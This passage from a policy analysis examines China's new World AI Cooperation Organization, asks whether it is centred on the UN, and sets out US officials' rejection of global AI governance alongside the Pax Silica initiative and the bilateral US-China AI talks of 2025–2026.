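Support for WAICO is also narrower than support for China's earlier resolution. More than 140 governments co-sponsored the resolution, while 38 have signed the treaty. Some of the rest may join later, since the agreement is only a few months old. But joining WAICO, unlike co-sponsoring a resolution, means paying annual dues and taking a visible place in a Chinese-led institution.

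### Xi's pledges in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, the day after the signing. He called WAICO "an important milestone in the history of AI development" and said that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and discusses it alongside American-led restrictions on advanced technology.

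The full speech, which appears in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), contains three pledges for the next five years:

- 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training courses and seminars.
- Centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groups of states: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, and the regional blocs of Southeast Asia (ASEAN) and of Latin America and the Caribbean (CELAC).
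- Access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

The training pledge works out at 1,000 places a year, about ten times the rate of China's earlier workshops for UN member states but still modest for the whole developing world. If only WAICO's members took part, each would get about 27 places a year.

The weather system may be the most useful of the three, because a government can use it without first building an AI industry. It is also the easiest to check, by counting whether 30 countries are using it in 2031. Xi did not give a budget for any of the pledges or offer computing power, which most of these countries lack. One participant in the Brookings discussion suggested that China had so far built capacity abroad more by releasing open models than by making diplomatic commitments.

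China made all three promises, and Xi assigned none of them to WAICO. None of the six groups named as partners for the centres is part of the UN.

### Is WAICO centred on the UN?

Some evidence supports China's position. The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. One of the three priorities Xinhua listed after the signing is to support the UN and carry out the Global Digital Compact. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, China also backed the "central role of the U.N. in global governance", the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

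Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many organizations outside the UN invoke its Charter, as NATO's members do in the first line of their treaty. A chair's statement gives the host's view, and Xi himself mentioned only the UN's "important role" in his speech the same day. Guterres's presence was a diplomatic success for China, and it would have been awkward for him to attend if he thought the project was undermining the UN. But he traced WAICO to a Chinese initiative, not to a UN decision. In that initiative, China had called for discussing an AI institution within the UN framework, and WAICO is outside it. Guterres also told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", but about 155 UN members are not part of WAICO.

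The case against mostly concerns who created and controls WAICO. China proposed it, drew up the plans, hosts it and receives the notifications from states that accept the treaty. The General Assembly never voted on it. The Chinese foreign ministry itself calls WAICO an "independent" intergovernmental organization. Tanner and colleagues write that China wants to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance, and SESEC interprets WAICO similarly.

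An organization can be legally independent and still belong to the UN system. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, has its own treaty, members and budget, but an agreement with the UN makes it a specialized agency. WAICO has no such agreement. Xinhua reported only that WAICO's members would explore cooperation with the UN in future.

Some of the criticisms also conflict with each other. Speakers at the Brookings discussion described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. If they are right, it is not much of a rival to anyone. Without a head or a budget, it currently competes with the UN only for attention, though it could become a rival later.

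For now, WAICO is compatible with the UN but not centred on it. Training is unlikely to cause much conflict, since developing countries want far more of it than anyone provides. The overlap is more serious in governance rules and technical standards, where two sets of answers can be worse than one. Several things would help to show which way WAICO is going:

- A formal agreement with the UN, or regular reports to the General Assembly, would tie WAICO to the UN system. If it is still only exploring cooperation after two or three years, the UN language in the treaty was probably decorative.
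- WAICO could help its members to take part in standards work at the ITU and the other established bodies. If it wrote its own specifications and asked members to adopt them, it would be competing with the ITU directly.
- Its courses and laboratories could join the UN-supported network of capacity-building centres. A separate programme that mainly introduced officials to Chinese suppliers would look more like export promotion.
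- When the Global Dialogue's mandate runs out after its May 2027 session, China and the other WAICO members could press for the Assembly to renew it. They could also let it lapse and offer WAICO's annual plenary as the place where governments discuss AI, which would be the clearest sign of rivalry.

Coordinated positions at the UN would be weaker evidence, because groups of states coordinate there all the time. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions, and it probably will. But a shared WAICO position on, say, access to computing power would at least bring the argument to a forum where all 193 members can answer it.

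## How US officials and analysts read China's proposals

The United States co-sponsored China's resolution in July 2024 but rejected global AI governance altogether in September 2025. The change of party explains only part of this shift. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI a year later. The second Trump administration declined to sign the non-binding declaration of the Paris AI summit in early 2025, but its officials had not yet rejected global AI governance as a whole.

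The White House went further in its plan of July 2025, complaining that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values". In their analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande summarize another of its complaints as the growing influence of the Chinese Communist Party. The White House itself complained more narrowly that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, but it put its recommendations under the broader heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies".

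The administration's main remedy is to export American AI. An executive order from the same month seeks worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". If enough countries bought American systems, the United States could set many of the rules in practice without negotiating them.

### The Security Council debate of September 2025

On 24 September 2025 South Korea, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a debate on AI and international security. Secretary-General Guterres opened it by asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. China and the United States spoke one after the other, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

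Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, supported a "central role" for the UN in global AI governance, a larger role than the 2024 resolution gives it. He welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and promised developing countries 200 capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also urged states to reject "high fences around a small yard" and "overstretching the concept of national security". Ma named no country, but "small yard, high fence" was the Biden administration's phrase for its technology controls.

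Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke next. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he told the Council. The transcript continues "in global governance of AI", but the written statement, which Robert Wright quotes in Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, has "and global governance". In the written version, Kratsios rejected global governance of any kind, not only centralized control, and American officials' later statements fit that version.

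Kratsios argued that a good future with AI depends on free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not bureaucratic management. He thought broad over-regulation would stifle innovation and make people more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also dismissed social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations. If the US government doubts that AI poses an existential risk, it has less reason to want an international body to manage that risk.

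He offered American technology instead. Allies and trade partners could buy "full stack" packages, which cover everything from chips to applications, and use them to build "sovereign AI ecosystems".

Russia also had doubts about the Security Council as a forum. Ma had called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable", but the Russian representative questioned whether AI in general fell within its mandate and complained that Western states held too many of its seats.

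### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The United States stayed away when the UN launched the Global Dialogue the next day. It had not forced a vote in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel by consensus, but it forced one in February 2026 over appointing the Panel's 40 members.

The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert on it. Newsday reported that Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

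Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. The United States wanted the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. But Kratsios had also rejected global governance at the September debate, which was about peace and security. China's representative wanted the Panel to treat AI capacity building as a "core issue", which would shift its work towards Beijing's preferred subject. That focus would also suit the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, whose speaker regretted that anyone had called a vote.

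Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi that month. The administration nevertheless sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in his office, to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. She ranked well below the officials China sends to such meetings. According to Tanner and colleagues, she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

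At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Influence, a vacuum or demand?

Caroli and Mande think the Chinese Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to weaken American leadership in AI and build soft power. They point to China's growing presence in standards bodies but concede that its results there have been mixed. They also argue that norms made by international consensus, as Ma proposed, would dilute American influence.

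That is probably right about China's motives, since governments seldom put this much diplomatic work into a subject without expecting to gain from it. But consensus would limit China's influence too, because any state can refuse to agree to a text it dislikes. China has more to gain from a process in which it chooses the agenda and the members, and it has more control over both in Shanghai than at the UN in New York.

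The same analysts also argue that American refusal leaves a "leadership vacuum" which China appears ready to fill. The evidence for this from the UN itself is fairly weak, because smaller states and independent experts have taken most of the leading roles. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the Panel and the Dialogue, El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue in Geneva, and neither of the Panel's co-chairs is Chinese.

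China has done more to fill the gap outside the UN, by founding WAICO. American refusal can't fully explain even that, because Premier Li proposed the organization two months before Kratsios spoke. Still, the Paris summit and the US plan had already shown Washington's direction, and a more active United States would have given governments an alternative.

A third reading starts with the countries China is courting. Four speakers at the Security Council explained what they wanted:

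- Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, the president of Somalia, warned of "digital colonialism" and wanted African control of data and home-grown innovation.
- Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He put investment in infrastructure first and said that Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies.
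- Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, asked the UN to lead in building a fairer system of governance, because a few countries and private companies had too much power over AI.
- Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, called China's 2024 resolution a "landmark achievement" and said that AI governance should rest on the legitimacy of the UN.

Only Asif, of the four, credited the Chinese resolution, and his country, Pakistan, is one of China's closest partners. Kabba praised the American resolution of March 2024. The speeches are therefore better evidence of demand than if all four had praised China. Mohamud and Attaf also asked for less dependence, which neither power readily offers, since a country that gets its models and data centres from China is no less dependent than one that gets them from the United States.

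Countries' own demands explain the votes better than Chinese influence does. Beijing is unlikely to have persuaded Germany or Canada to support the Scientific Panel, and developing countries wanted help with AI before China offered any. China's motives will still affect what help it gives next. If Beijing mainly wants markets, it will offer generous training and demonstrations but be less willing to help countries build systems that compete with its own.

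### Could the UN exert "centralized control"?

In *Kratsios On AI*, a short commentary for the American think tank Lexington Institute, Steidler praises Kratsios for making clear that there is "no way" the UN will dictate American AI policy. Steidler also credits him with reminding the UN who is "driving the AI train globally" and conveying that the United States will lead in AI "in perpetuity".

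The UN has almost no means of dictating US AI policy. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cannot make rules, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Security Council resolutions can be, but the United States can veto them. A UN body could not inspect an American laboratory or delay the release of an American model unless Washington agreed.

Kratsios was describing a real ambition, however. Guterres asked for regulatory frameworks in the same debate, and Panama's foreign minister said the world urgently needed an international one. American officials may also fear a slower process than a treaty, in which national regulators could copy UN language into their laws and ministries could write international standards into their contracts, until American companies had to comply in dozens of markets. That fear is reasonable, but it is a reason to take part and influence the language.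 The Panel seems a particularly poor target, because governments would still regulate AI without its reports, but with less evidence.

Wright criticises the appeal to sovereignty itself, arguing that it would not protect Americans from a pandemic started abroad with an AI-designed pathogen, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. He adds that a race to superintelligence could end in war, because whichever country was behind would have a strong incentive to cripple the leader's AI development, perhaps by force. These dangers are good reasons for an agreement between governments, above all between Washington and Beijing, but weaker reasons for the current UN process, which has no power over them.

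### American exports and Chinese controls

The United States seeks much the same kind of influence through its AI export programme that American officials say China seeks. A country that runs its public services on American chips and models will tend to adopt American technical standards, and the US export order lists governance models among the things Washington wants the world to adopt. The US approach differs in that the aim is stated openly and the programme relies mostly on sales by private companies, which buyers can refuse.

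A "sovereign" AI system still depends on American permission if it is built on American technology. Participants in the July 2026 Brookings discussion said that many of Washington's partners wanted reassurance about access to frontier models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. They also said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable.

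China's domestic rules weaken its case. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many need a security assessment first. These rules are compatible with China's proposals, which leave each state free to regulate AI as it likes, but they are harder to reconcile with Ma's call for an open and non-discriminatory environment, since a foreign company must accept political censorship to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules also lend some support to American worries about standards for surveillance, although the 2024 resolution does not promote such standards.

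Beijing replies that Washington overstretches the concept of national security to hold back a competitor. American controls have spread. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department moved to tighten access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Data centre owners in other countries may lose business as a result.

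But the same chips can train a model for a hospital or a cyberattack, so there is a security case for some controls. Ma offered no test for when a government has stretched the idea of national security too far. China has cited national security to justify its own export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip the United States will license to them, as China builds its own supply. If he is right, Chinese policy is also partly responsible for the separation.

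### Pax Silica and the two-bloc picture

Pax Silica is the closest American counterpart to WAICO. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Ten partners joined at its second summit in Washington on 25–26 June 2026, which brought the total to 24.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, subject to ratification |
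| Size | 24 signatories, including the EU | 29 signatories in July 2026, 38 by November |
| Main business | Supply chains and investment | Capacity building, standards and governance |
| Known money | Three grants planned, of $1 million to $50 million each | Members' dues, not yet set |

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has produced much so far. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. They had similar doubts about WAICO. One practical Pax Silica project is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by verifying their origin. The State Department plans to test it first in Panama's ports.

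Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica, which it joined in June, and WAICO, whose agreement it signed three weeks later. Between those dates, a UN agency named it as a member of a new commission on AI that brings together heads of state and technology executives. Joining several groups makes sense for a mineral exporter that lies between Russia and China and wants American investment. Pax Silica and WAICO offer different things, and neither bars its members from joining the other.

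Despite one exception, Pax Silica and WAICO still have largely separate memberships, as the two-bloc picture suggests. None of the other nine partners that joined Pax Silica in June had signed the WAICO treaty by August. The picture is more clearly wrong at the UN. Costa Rica and El Salvador, which helped to create and run the UN process that Washington calls overreach, both joined Pax Silica in June. So did Panama, nine months after calling for an international regulatory framework. These governments evidently see no contradiction between joining American supply chains and supporting UN governance. Some participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together encourage people to think in terms of two camps.

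### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but has opened direct talks on AI with China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to new AI safety talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

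According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first session of the US–China AI dialogue took place in September during trade talks in the United States. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round, but it is unclear whether that round took place as a separate meeting. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

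Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he argued that an American technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. EconoTimes noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Bessent's statement is therefore the main evidence for the military understanding.

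Competition between the United States and China explains much of their policy on chips and exports, but the two governments can still discuss dangers they share. American officials' views on risk have changed since Kratsios dismissed existential risk in 2025, but their view of the UN has not.

China wants to pursue AI governance through both the UN and bilateral talks with the United States. When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was a sufficient framework for global AI governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel, but also called exchanges with Washington an important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yet Beijing has agreed to handle incident alerts, the most urgent part of the work, with only the United States, so the other 191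 UN members would have to learn of a serious incident some other way.
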